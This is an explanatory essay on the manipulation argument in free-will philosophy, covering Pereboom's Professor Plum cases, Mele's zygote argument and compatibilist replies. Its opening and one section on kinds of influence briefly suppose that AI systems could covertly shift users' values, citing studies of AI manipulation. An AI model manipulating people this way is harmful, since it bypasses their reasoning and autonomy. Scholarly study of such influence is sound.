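# Covert shaping of a person's values and the manipulation argument against compatibilism

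## Responsibility, determinism and what it is to hold a value

Philosophers of free will ask whether a person is to blame for acting on values that someone or something else instilled in her. This is an old worry about upbringing and indoctrination. It took a sharper form in the 1990s with the manipulation argument, a family of thought experiments in which neuroscientists or designers engineer a person's desires. It may now be becoming a practical problem, because many people talk every day with AI systems that could shift their values without their noticing.

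### Determinism and the two camps

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, an entry in a reference work by academic philosophers, makes this more exact. Take a complete description of the world at one time and add the laws of nature. If the two together logically entail the complete description at every later time, the world is deterministic. With $S(t)$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $L$ for the laws:

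$$S(t) \wedge L \models S(t') \quad \text{for every } t' > t$$

Determinism differs from fatalism, the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does, because in a deterministic world people's choices are among the causes of what happens later. Determinism also does not make the future predictable, since a chaotic system can obey deterministic laws and still be impossible for anyone inside the same world to predict.

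Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Many people take the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics to count against it, but rival interpretations preserve it. This matters less for questions about blame than one might expect. The philosopher Ted Honderich argues that even if particles behave randomly, ordinary cause and effect may still govern brains and choices. And a world with one chance event every thousand years would be strictly indeterministic, but that would make it no more comforting than a deterministic one.

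Compatibilists hold that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (in the free-will sense of the word), believe that determinism is false and that some human choices are free as a result. Other incompatibilists think that chance is no better a basis for responsibility than necessity, and conclude that nobody is responsible whether or not determinism is true.

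The best-known case for incompatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts are not up to us. David Lewis replied in 1981 that the argument relies on an ambiguity. Compatibilists do not have to claim that anyone can break a law of nature. They only have to make the weaker claim that a person can do something such that, if she did it, some law would have been broken. Philosophers still disagree about whether this claim is too weak to be worth anything.

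### The kind of blame at issue

A person who presses a switch that sets off an explosion is causally responsible for the damage, but she may not be blameworthy at all if she had no reason to expect the explosion. There is also more than one kind of blameworthiness, and people often talk past one another because they conflate them.

Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic about moral responsibility, calls the contested kind of responsibility basic desert. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) reproduces, an act is a person's own in the relevant way when, if she understood that it was wrong, she would deserve blame for it "just because she has performed the action", whether or not the blame would do any good. Caruso and Morris suggest isolating the idea by imagining an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after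 death, when this can no longer deter or improve anyone. If that judge could ever have a reason to treat two people differently for what they did in life, the reason would have to be basic desert.

Forward-looking blame is justified by its effects rather than by desert. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where a motive should be applied so that punishment and reward have their intended effect. A parent who scolds a small child for hitting often thinks this way, and determinism does not threaten the practice, because scolding is itself one of the causes of how the child behaves. The standard objection is that this account leaves out the wrongdoer. If only results count, blaming someone known to be innocent could sometimes be justified. Pereboom rejects basic desert but keeps much of ordinary blame on the grounds that it protects potential victims, repairs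 relationships and contributes to the wrongdoer's moral formation. Someone who accepts the manipulation argument can therefore still object to cruelty and lock up dangerous people, but she has to give up the thought that they deserve it.

Legal liability is a third matter. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, observes that a judge does not require a defendant to have controlled the whole process that formed his character, a requirement that would rule out legal responsibility from the start. The judge asks whether the defendant exercised ordinary choice and control, as someone planning a crime does and a sleepwalker does not. A court could therefore convict a man whose character someone else had engineered without settling whether he deserved blame in the basic sense.

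### Three compatibilist conditions

Compatibilists must explain what separates responsible people from those who aren't responsible, given that determinism would apply to both. Earlier compatibilists held that a person acts freely if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will tests this analysis on Luke, an agoraphobe whose fear stops him from even choosing to go outside. Luke would go out if he chose to, so the analysis counts him as able to leave the house, even though he plainly isn't.

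In 1969 Harry Frankfurt moved the debate away from whether a person could have done otherwise. In his example, Jones decides to do something that another man, Black, wants him to do. Black is ready to take over Jones's deliberation if Jones begins to waver. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons.

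Critics answer with a dilemma. If some earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, an incompatibilist will not grant that he is responsible for it, and if nothing guarantees it, Jones could have decided differently. The debate continues, but it has turned many compatibilists towards sourcehood, which means being the origin of one's act in the way that responsibility requires. The three most influential accounts of sourcehood are easiest to compare using a single minor wrong. Suppose Ana falsely tells her brother she has a fever to avoid spending Saturday carrying his furniture up the stairs.

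Frankfurt's own account, from 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Ana's desire for a lazy Saturday is a first-order desire. If she also wants that desire to move her to act, or wants it not to, that is a higher-order desire. Her will is the first-order desire that does move her to act. Frankfurt's condition is that her will accord with her higher-order desires, so that she is moved by what she wants to be moved by. He contrasts two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The willing addict endorses the craving and takes the drug freely. The unwilling addict fights it but takes the drug anyway, and is "helplessly violated by his own desires". When Ana lies, she meets the condition if she is content to be someone who guards her weekends, but not if she is disgusted with herself and wishes that her concern for her brother had moved her instead.

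Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are only more desires. If it is unclear whether Ana's wish for a lazy Saturday represents her, it is equally unclear why her wish about that wish should, and adding a third level of desire does not help. Watson appealed instead to the person's values, meaning her judgments about what is worth doing. On this account, Ana is the source of the lie if her motive accords with those judgments, that is, if she thinks a free Saturday is worth lying to her brother for. Ana could meet Frankfurt's condition but not Watson's. She might want to be ruled by her own comfort because she admires a friend who lives that way, but judge, when she thinks about it, that her brother has the better claim.

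John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in a 1998 book, ask less about Ana's attitude to her motives and more about how the process behind the act would behave if the reasons changed. They call that process the mechanism. In Ana's case it is ordinary deliberation. She is responsible only if the mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive, and this has two parts:

- *Receptivity.* The mechanism must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, moral reasons among them. If Ana would count a sprained wrist as reason enough to go and help her brother, she should count a broken arm as reason enough too.
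- *Reactivity.* There must be at least one possible situation, with the same laws of nature and the same mechanism at work, in which she has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

The second part is deliberately weak. Ana meets it if she would have turned up had her brother broken his arm and had nobody else to ask. Luke does not meet it, because no reason would get him out of the door while the phobia controls what he does. Fischer and Ravizza refer to mechanisms because of Jones. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever the reasons, but his own deliberation could have responded to them if Black didn't intervene. They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which makes her history relevant.

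The three accounts treat weakness of will differently. If Ana lies while despising herself for it, she fails Frankfurt's condition and Watson's. If those conditions are necessary for responsibility, she looks like the unwilling addict, which seems far too kind to her. Fischer and Ravizza can blame her, since her deliberation was in working order and she simply gave in. A defender of Frankfurt or Watson can say that their conditions are sufficient for responsibility but not necessary, and add a separate clause for the weak-willed. This change makes little difference here, because the manipulation argument attacks the claim that the conditions are sufficient.

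Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions include no requirement about where Ana's attitudes came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups them as "coherentist" accounts of self-government. On such accounts, neither the origin nor the content of a person's higher attitudes affects whether she governs herself, so she need not have done anything to acquire them.

### Values, desires and beliefs

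Watson later conceded that his early work had conflated valuing a thing with judging it good. The two differ, since a man can believe that opera is a great art and have no desire to go. Most philosophers now prefer a fuller sense of valuing, in which to value something is to have a fairly stable set of dispositions towards it. Someone who values her brother gives his needs weight when she decides what to do, worries when he is ill, is pleased when things go well for him, and will accept some burden for his sake.

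A passing desire has little of this structure. Ana's wish for a lazy Saturday will be gone by Monday, whether or not she gets her way, and she will not reproach herself if she forgets it. Her concern for her brother outlasts the weekend on which she ignored it, and it is why she feels bad about the lie. Values also shape many of people's particular choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a paper on how to make AI systems serve human ends, argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons. On that view, a preference is evidence of a value but can mislead. Ana's choice to stay at home one Saturday, for example, is poor evidence that she does not care about her brother.

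A factual belief, by contrast, represents how things are, and it guides conduct only together with something the person cares about. A change of belief can therefore change what someone does without changing her values. Suppose a friend tells Ana, falsely, that her brother has hired movers, so she stays at home with a clear conscience instead of helping him move. She still cares about him, which is why she will be angry when she learns the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy describes the general pattern, in which a person who is committed to avoiding something does it without realising, and so in one sense has never authorised the act.

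So one rough way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to correct the belief and see what happens. If Ana goes back to helping her brother, the friend had changed only her beliefs. If she learns that there were no movers and still doesn't care whether he has help, her values have changed. The test is imperfect because some values rest on beliefs, as when a person cares about a charity because she thinks it saves lives, and because believing a falsehood for years can wear away a concern that would survive a week's deception.

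The distinction also affects how to read experiments on influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI model, then gave them the chance to commit money. These tasks measure belief and behaviour. A participant who is persuaded to favour an investment may still want the same thing as before, a better return.

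### Four ways to influence a person

Most ways of changing what other people do are not manipulation. In rational persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine and reject. A friend who reminds Ana that her brother drove all night to help her move last year is doing this. If Ana comes to care more about him as a result, her values have changed without anyone wronging her.

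Coercion changes the options a person faces. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents sway one another, defines it as changing the incentives attached to a target's choices by threatening and imposing costs. If an employer tells Ana to work on Saturday or lose her job, the threat doesn't change her beliefs about her brother or her concern for him.

Deception works on the beliefs, by feeding in falsehoods. The friend with the story about the movers is deceiving Ana.

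Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. Akbulut and colleagues define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and they count deception as a special case of it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists some philosophers who agree that deception is a kind of manipulation and others who think the reverse. An older approach places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, finds this too loose and borrows an example from Robert Noggle. Dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion by reasons nor coercion, yet it does not look like manipulation.

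Perhaps the most influential proposal is that manipulation is influence that the victim is not, or could not easily be, aware of. Klenk points out that this leaves open whether the victim must be unaware of the intended outcome, the psychological means, or how the message came about. Some familiar tactics also hide very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk or withdraw friendship among its examples of manipulation, and the target of a threatened sulk usually knows what is going on.

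Most everyday manipulators want someone to do a particular thing. The friend who sulks wants Ana's company on Saturday and isn't trying to change her character. The neuroscientists in the philosophers' cases reshape what a person wants or how she reasons, and they do it so well that she endorses the result, judges it good and still responds to reasons.

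## The manipulation argument and its main cases

A person remade this thoroughly is a problem for compatibilists because she still meets their conditions for moral responsibility. Waller (2019), in *Free Will*, gives the example of Jan, who is late for a Broadway play. She runs into a group of pedestrians, knowing that somebody may get hurt, and an elderly person falls and is seriously injured. Jan can weigh reasons and act on them, her desires are coherent and nobody is coercing her, so she looks blameworthy. Now suppose that she went to bed the night before as a moral saint, and that scientists altered her psychology so that she would sincerely endorse selfish and reckless acts. Philosophers expect most readers to stop blaming her once they learn this, although she is otherwise just as they first pictured her when she runs into the group.

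Opponents of compatibilism turn this reaction into an argument:

1. A manipulated agent such as Jan is not morally responsible for her act, although she meets the conditions that compatibilists lay down.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility separates her from a person in a deterministic world who meets the same conditions and whom nobody has manipulated.
3. So that person is not morally responsible either.

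In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer calls (1) the no-responsibility premise and (2) the no-difference premise. Responsibility here means basic desert. The no-responsibility premise rests mainly on a reaction to a story. The no-difference premise is more of a challenge to opponents, since anyone who rejects it has to say what the difference is.

The argument works only if the victim meets the compatibilists' conditions. Suppose the scientists had given Jan an urge to run that no reason could have checked. A compatibilist would excuse her because she would be like Luke, the agoraphobe who would not leave the house for any reason. Most people in a deterministic world are not like Luke, so the no-difference premise would be false. The premise also fails if the victim lacks any other capacity that a compatibilist requires, so philosophers who write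 these cases give the victim all of them. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, observes that one can stipulate this because the plausible compatibilist conditions seem consistent with one another. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, also grants the victim any condition that somebody might propose in future, as long as it fits the story.

A manipulated agent can't meet the condition that nobody has manipulated her. Some compatibilists add this condition, but they then have to explain why it matters whether Jan's values came from a scientist or from her childhood, since she controlled neither.

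### Taylor's physiologist and Kane's planned community

Philosophers told stories of this kind well before the argument took its present form. Richard Taylor used one against soft determinism, which combines determinism with a simple compatibilism. On the version he attacked, an act is free if it comes from the agent's own inner states, such as desires and choices, and nothing outside impedes it. In *Metaphysics* (second edition, 1974), Taylor imagines that a physiologist has wired him to a panel of buttons. One button gives him the volition to raise his hand, and the hand goes up. Another makes him want to kick. The physiologist then puts a rifle in Taylor's hands, aims it at a passer-by and presses the button for squeezing the trigger.

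Each of these movements comes from Taylor's own volition and is unimpeded, so soft determinists have to call it free. Taylor thinks he has described a puppet. Lee's *Soft Determinism* (2004) summarises the underlying complaint that, if determinism is true, the inner states behind a supposedly free act are themselves determined and could not have been otherwise.

The story is effective against the definition Taylor had in view. It is weaker against the accounts of Frankfurt, Watson, and Fischer and Ravizza, because all three are consistent with calling the wired man a puppet. He doesn't deliberate, and he would squeeze the trigger whatever reasons there were against it. Nothing suggests that he wants to be moved by the volition or thinks the shooting worthwhile.

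In another of Taylor's examples, summarised in the study notes *soft determinism*, somebody gives a person drugs over a period until he craves them. This is closer to the later debate, because the craving stays with him and he acts on it himself. But compatibilists already treat compulsive cravings as an excuse, at least when the addict fights them.

Robert Kane, a libertarian, considered manipulation without compulsion. The lecture slides *Kane on Free Will and Determinism* (2009) set out his distinction between surface freedom and freedom of the will. People have surface freedom when they can satisfy their desires, for instance by buying what they like and travelling where they please. Freedom of the will is control over the desires themselves that makes a person ultimately responsible for what she does. A person could have full surface freedom while somebody else decided what she would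 want.

Kane's illustration is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. The community's designers condition its members from childhood to want what it can provide. The members do as they like, and nobody has to threaten or restrain them. Kane thinks they still lack free will, and that many compatibilist accounts capture only the kind of freedom the members have.

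This may not be what makes Skinner's community disturbing. *What's Wrong with Walden Two?* argues that the novel promises people too much personal control rather than too little. On this view, a properly lived human life has to remain open to unforeseen reversals, which the planners have abolished. If that is right, unease about the community is poor evidence for Kane's view of free will. The later arguments face the same problem, because a reader can be sure that something has gone wrong in a case of manipulation and still be mistaken about what it is.

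### Professor Plum

Pereboom's version places a case like Taylor's at one end of a series and ordinary life at the other. It first appeared in 1995, in a paper called "Determinism al Dente". Pereboom reworked it in *Living without Free Will* (2001) and again in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). Caruso (2014), in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, sets out the latest version. In each of four cases Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for some personal advantage, and kills her. Pereboom stipulates that the decision meets five conditions taken from well-known compatibilists:

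- *Character.* The decision is not out of character, since selfish reasons generally weigh too heavily with Plum. This condition comes from David Hume.
- *No irresistible desire.* Plum could resist the desire that moves him. This too is Hume's.
- *Higher-order desires.* Plum wants to be moved by his desire to kill White, as Frankfurt requires.
- *Reasons-responsiveness.* Plum would have decided against the murder had he expected worse consequences for himself. Fischer and Ravizza's account is the model here.
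- *Moral self-regulation.* Plum has the general ability to understand moral reasons and govern himself by them, and he usually does so when he has little to gain by acting badly. The philosopher Jay Wallace proposed this condition in 1994.

In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with radio-like technology. Just before he begins to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to decide to murder her. He would not have killed her if they had not pressed it. Plum is often selfish anyway, so this type of reasoning is not foreign to him, and it would have led him to hold back if his reasons had been different.

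In Case 2 the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that decades later, in exactly these circumstances, he will decide to kill White. They don't intervene again. His reasoning and decision take place in his brain just as they did in Case 1.

In Case 3, Plum's community shapes how he reasons, and no neuroscientists are involved. Its training practices encourage self-interest, and they take effect before he is old enough to resist or change them. As an adult he reaches the same decision by the same process.

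Case 4 is ordinary determinism. Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and he reasons selfishly and kills White as before.

Pereboom expects readers to find it obvious that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He then asks what could make Plum responsible in the next case. The early programming differs from the button mainly in how long before the murder the interference happens, and it seems arbitrary to excuse Plum if the gap is a few seconds but not if it is forty years. The communal training differs from the programming in method, but both leave Plum with the same way of reasoning, which he had no chance to prevent. Case 4 removes the people who shaped him. Pereboom argues that this makes no difference, since Plum would be no more responsible in the earlier cases if a machine that nobody had designed had done the neuroscientists' work. He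 concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and that nobody else in a deterministic world is responsible either.

The intermediate cases keep each step small. According to *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (Demetriou, 2010), Pereboom expects readers to initially think Plum is responsible when his training shaped him. The series is meant to dislodge that judgment by making them look for a difference between the cases and fail to find one. But a person can be sure that two ends of a series differ without being able to say where the change occurs, as with the colours between red and orange. Pereboom's challenge has force because compatibilists claim to know what responsibility depends on, and the conditions they usually mention are the same in every case.

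### Why Pereboom rewrote Case 1

The 1995 version came before Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book. Pereboom's 2001 version incorporates their account by explicitly giving Plum's reasoning the components of moderate reasons-responsiveness. This became the standard version, and it differs from the later one in several ways. The neuroscientists create Plum in both of the first two cases. In Case 3, as Demetriou describes it, overbearing parents impose a rigorous training on him. The important difference is in what the neuroscientists do to Plum in Case 1. They produce "his every state from moment to moment" instead of pressing a button once and leaving him to think.

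That phrase makes it easy to excuse Plum, but it also obscures what he is doing. Demetriou points out that Pereboom also describes Plum as regulating his behaviour by moral reasons, at least when selfish reasons are weak. If the neuroscientists directly produce each state of Plum's reasoning, it is unclear what he could still regulate.

Demetriou turns this into a dilemma. If Plum controls his conduct despite the radio signals, the interference is harmless, and a compatibilist can hold him responsible. If the neuroscientists control it instead of him, he is not responsible, but he also fails the two conditions that require him to regulate himself, so compatibilists can excuse him on their own terms. His case would then show nothing about ordinary people, who do regulate themselves even if determinism is true.

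The 2014 version is much less exposed to this. The button briefly strengthens a tendency Plum already has, and he then does the reasoning himself. Fischer reports that Pereboom adopted the idea from Seth Shabo and that it preserves Plum's agency. Pereboom says that Plum's states and acts still show the regularities expected of a genuine agent, including the ways they would have varied had things been different.

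The repair makes Plum's innocence less obvious. A man whom neuroscientists control from moment to moment is plainly not to blame, but it is much less clear that briefly making a man more selfish than usual removes his blame. Fischer thinks that if the neuroscientists give Plum a strong urge that he could still resist, Plum may be responsible for the murder, though considerably less blameworthy. In general, the more the neuroscientists do, the clearer it seems that Plum is innocent, but the less plausible it seems that he meets the compatibilists' conditions. Pereboom needs an intermediate case in which Plum is clearly innocent and still meets those conditions.

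### Does Plum meet the conditions?

In the 2014 version of Case 1, Plum meets most of the compatibilist conditions. Frankfurt's is the easiest to meet, since it concerns only how Plum's desires fit together when he acts, and Pereboom can stipulate that they fit. Watson's condition is not among the five, but we can add it by supposing that Plum also judges the advantage to be worth a murder. Wallace's condition concerns a general ability, which a momentary rise in selfishness doesn't remove.

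It is a little harder to show that Plum meets Hume's condition about character. Plum is often selfish and sometimes very selfish, so the murder is not wildly out of character, but without the button he would have let White live. Someone who thinks blame is fitting because an act reveals a person's lasting character could reasonably say that this act reveals the button's effect rather than Plum's lasting character. Pereboom can avoid the problem by moving to Case 2, where Plum has had a selfish character all his life.

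Fischer also has a doubt about irresistibility. Readers know that the reasoning is strongly egoistic, but they don't know whether such reasoning could ever lead to anything except murder. Pereboom stipulates that it would have led Plum to refrain in some other situations, which largely answers this doubt but leaves open how different those situations would have to be.

The five conditions' most serious omission is a requirement from Fischer and Ravizza's account, that the mechanism behind an act be the agent's own as well as reasons-responsive. An agent makes a mechanism her own by coming to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame, and she must base this view on the evidence in an appropriate way. Fischer argues that Plum fails the requirement in Case 1, because the neuroscientists have replaced his ordinary practical reasoning with something he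 never took responsibility for.

Pereboom replies that taking responsibility is a causal process, so the neuroscientists could induce that too. Fischer answers that the clause about evidence is meant to exclude this, but he admits that the clause needs much more development. The dispute is unresolved, and Plum meets the condition only if Pereboom is right.

Fischer's objection has little force against Case 2, however, and he doesn't claim otherwise. In that case the neuroscientists give Plum his starting dispositions and then leave him alone, and he grows up and takes responsibility for his own way of reasoning as other people do. Fischer thinks Plum meets every condition in Case 2 and is responsible. Pereboom, as Demetriou notes, thinks Case 2 is a sufficient counterexample to compatibilism even without the button. The two therefore nearly agree about which conditions the programmed Plum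 satisfies but disagree about whether he is to blame. A case in which nobody interferes after the very beginning would be the best test of that disagreement.

### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele supplied such a case, and presented the argument built on it most fully in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws, so she can work out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with one exact arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a person who will bring the event about. She assembles the zygote accordingly.

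The zygote becomes Ernie, who at thirty is mentally healthy and has ideal self-control. He deliberates well, his beliefs are good enough for informed decisions, and nobody has coerced him into any relevant attitude. Any values he couldn't give up play no part in motivating him. After deliberating, he judges that a certain act is best, performs it for that reason, and so causes the event that Diana wanted. Mele designed Ernie to satisfy the conditions that Mele thinks a compatibilist should regard as sufficient for acting freely. Kearns suggests amending the case so that Diana plans everything Ernie ever does, and Mele makes the same change. Otherwise one could say that Ernie is responsible for his other actions and that this responsibility somehow carries over to the one she planned.

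The argument from this case, in its 2006 form, runs as follows:

1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
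3. So determinism precludes free action and moral responsibility.

Starting at conception avoids several objections that a compatibilist might otherwise raise. Jan was a saint before the scientists intervened, so they arguably displaced values that were really hers, but Ernie had no earlier values to displace. Nobody supplants his reasoning, because the only reasoning he has ever had developed as he grew up. Demetriou's question about who is in control when Plum decides doesn't arise for Ernie either, since Diana finished her work thirty years before he acts. Mele doubts that "manipulation" is the right word, because nobody can manipulate a thing that doesn't exist yet, and prefers to speak of original design. Kearns is willing to say that Diana manipulates Ernie and thinks that nothing of substance depends on the choice of word.

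The remaining difference is that Diana had a purpose. To show that this doesn't matter, Mele imagines a second deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in Mary at the same moment in the normal way. The Ernie of that universe does exactly what Diana's Ernie does throughout his life. Neither had any say in what produced his zygote, in the rest of the universe at that time, or in the laws of nature. It is hard to see how one could be free and the other not. Some compatibilists nevertheless insist that Diana's intention makes the difference.

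Mele doesn't accept the argument. He has no firm intuition that Ernie lacks responsibility, so he is undecided about the no-responsibility premise, though he says the argument is a significant part of why he doesn't endorse compatibilism. The trade-off in Plum's story is sharper here. Ernie resembles an ordinary person more closely than Plum does in the button case, which makes the no-difference premise very strong. But that resemblance also makes it easier to see Ernie as an ordinary responsible adult with an unusual origin.

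### Generalising from a case and explaining it

Pereboom's and Mele's arguments look alike, but there are two ways to support the step from the victim to everyone else. Mele's general pattern, which he calls the straight manipulation argument, claims that the victim in a single case is not responsible and that no significant difference separates that case from any ordinary act in a deterministic universe. It doesn't explain why the victim is not responsible. One can defend the second claim by arguing that each candidate difference is irrelevant, which leaves the compatibilist to find another.

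Pereboom does offer an explanation. He holds that the best account of why Plum is not responsible in all four cases is that factors beyond his control causally determine his decision. Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, calls arguments of this kind diagnostic. (Mickelson published the earlier paper on Plum under the name Demetriou.) With Pereboom's diagnosis filled in, the pattern is:

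1. Some feature of Plum's situation makes him not responsible for killing White.
2. That feature is that factors beyond his control causally determined his decision.
3. The same feature is present whenever anyone acts in an ordinary deterministic world.
4. So nobody in such a world is responsible, and causal determination is the reason.

Mickelson thinks Mele's 2006 argument conflates the two patterns. Its conclusion that determinism *precludes* responsibility sounds like an explanation, but neither premise attributes the lack of responsibility to determinism. At most, the premises show that determinism and responsibility never occur together. By 2013 Mele had dropped the "because" from the first premise and weakened the conclusion to the claim that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Mickelson regards this version as valid.

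How much this matters depends on what one wants to prove. If its premises are true, the straight argument establishes incompatibilism as philosophers usually define it. Mickelson reserves the word "incompatibilism" for the stronger view that determinism is what takes responsibility away. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument illustrates how the first view could be true and the stronger one false. Strawson holds that to be truly responsible, a person would have to have created her own nature from nothing, which is impossible for anyone, even God. If he is right, nobody is responsible whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic, so determinism is not what takes responsibility away.

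The diagnostic argument therefore has to rule out a rival explanation. Mickelson suggests that the best explanation of Ernie's case may be constitutive luck, meaning that he didn't make himself the kind of person he is. That would be true even in a world full of chance. Someone who accepts this explanation ends up as sceptical about responsibility as Pereboom, but for a reason that doesn't depend on determinism.

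Kearns changes Ernie's story to challenge the idea that people excuse the victim because his acts are determined. Suppose the universe is indeterministic and, because of how Diana built the zygote, there is a small chance every few seconds that Ernie will become incapacitated. If he never does, he will perform every act on Diana's list. He is lucky and performs them all, but nothing determined that he would. If Ernie was unfree in the original story, he hardly seems freer now, when the only alternative to Diana's plan was incapacitation. Mele had earlier altered Pereboom's cases in much the same way. These examples are fairly damaging to the appeal to determinism. Pereboom can reply with his undesigned machine, but that case only counts against the rival explanation that another agent is at fault, and doesn't show that determinism is the reason people excuse the victim.

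The manipulation argument also requires that the explanation of why the victim isn't responsible apply to ordinary people. Even a correct explanation may not, including one that cites some form of determination. In the 2001 story, neuroscientists determine Plum's decision by producing each of his states directly. If being determined in that way is what excuses him, a person whose genes and upbringing determine her choices may have no excuse. An incompatibilist could try to close this gap with the Consequence Argument, but then, as Mickelson remarks, the cases of Plum and Ernie would contribute nothing to the argument.

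The straight argument avoids these problems by not explaining anything. Kearns doubts that it can, at least in the 2006 wording, and asks what "because" refers to. If Ernie is unfree because his acts are determined, only someone who is already an incompatibilist will accept the premise. If he is unfree because of determinism and Diana's design together, then ordinary people, whom nobody designed, differ from him significantly. If the design is enough without determinism, it is unclear why ordinary determinism should resemble it. Mele later removed the "because", so the argument can be stated without choosing among these answers. But anyone who is unsure about Ernie will still want to know why he is not responsible, and the straight argument's only support is the reader's intuition.

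Both forms of the argument succeed only if the judgment that the victim is not responsible is more secure than the belief that ordinary people in a deterministic world sometimes are, because the no-difference premise implies only that either both are responsible or neither is. Fischer points out that neither argument requires anyone to begin with the goddess or the neuroscientists. A philosopher who begins with Case 4 and finds Plum responsible there can carry that verdict back through the series to Case 1. Michael McKenna has developed this possibility into a reply.

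## The reply that manipulated people can be responsible

McKenna calls this a hard-line reply. A hard-liner grants that nothing relevant separates the manipulated person from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and concludes that the manipulated person may be responsible too. A soft-liner looks for a relevant difference between them. De Marco and Cyr (2024) point out in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that philosophers can take a hard line on some cases and a soft line on others. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes Fischer's core strategy as soft-line, but Fischer takes a hard line on the version of Plum whom neuroscientists program only at birth.

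Many hard-liners expect soft-line replies to fail in the long run, because an opponent can answer any condition a soft-liner adds with a new story in which the victim meets it. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore 2024) quotes a more principled reason from Andrew Khoury. Compatibilists believe that some deterministic process is enough to produce a responsible agent. A skilled enough manipulator could presumably start that process, and the resulting agent would be both manipulated and responsible.

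### Frankfurt on engineered character

Frankfurt took the hard line without qualification. In a 2002 reply to Fischer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* reproduces, he considers a manipulator who gives someone a whole new character, not just some new thoughts and feelings. He holds that the manipulated person is responsible for the choices the new character leads to.

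Frankfurt points out that people are "inevitably fashioned and sustained" by circumstances they don't control, and that such circumstances can change a person radically without ending her responsibility. He thinks responsibility depends on the structure of the person's mind when she acts, not on whether natural forces or another person's designs changed her. On this view, Jan, whom scientists turned overnight from a saint into a reckless egoist, is to blame for running into the pedestrians if she identifies with her new desires. Frankfurt's later work also requires her to stand behind those desires wholeheartedly, which excludes someone who has merely given up resisting them. But a manipulator could presumably produce wholeheartedness too.

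The position is consistent, but it gives an undecided reader little reason to adopt it. Incompatibilists agree that nobody controls the circumstances that formed them, and conclude from this that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible. Frankfurt also needs the claim that people stay responsible when natural causes remake them, and if those causes are deterministic, the two sides disagree about that claim.

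### McKenna runs the cases backwards

McKenna's 2008 reply to Pereboom relies on much less. Pereboom moves from the button (Case 1) through programming at birth and communal training to ordinary determinism (Case 4). McKenna starts with Case 4 and imagines an open-minded inquirer who has not yet decided whether determinism rules out responsibility. He wants her to look closely at what Plum is like. In a 2014 paper he adds that Plum can feel remorse, ambivalence or pride about killing White, and that he developed morally as psychologically healthy people do. McKenna argues that the inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that this man is responsible, so she should at least be agnostic.

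She then takes Pereboom's steps in reverse. If nothing relevant separates Case 4 from Case 3, she should be agnostic about Case 3 too, and the same reasoning applies to Case 2 and Case 1. She is still undecided when she reaches the button, but Pereboom needs her to be confident that Plum is not responsible. McKenna doesn't have to show that Plum is responsible. He counts a stalemate as a victory for compatibilists because Pereboom is the one making the argument, and it needs a decisive result to succeed.

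Moore objects that a stalemate helps compatibilists less than this suggests. Compatibilists also compete with libertarians, who deny that factors beyond a person's control determine her free choices and so don't have to explain how she could be responsible despite them. This is a fair point about which theory to prefer overall, but it doesn't make Pereboom's argument succeed. Moore also acknowledges that libertarians have their own problems with chance.

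McKenna also tries to explain why readers react so differently to Case 1 and Case 4. He suggests that our intuitions evolved along with ordinary practices of praise and blame, and become indecisive in very different contexts. Hard-liners also point to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. People still hold them responsible. But these examples support the hard-line reply less than its defenders would like, because a new father usually keeps much of what he cared about before and can use it to assess what has changed, while Jan woke up without the values that would have made her object.

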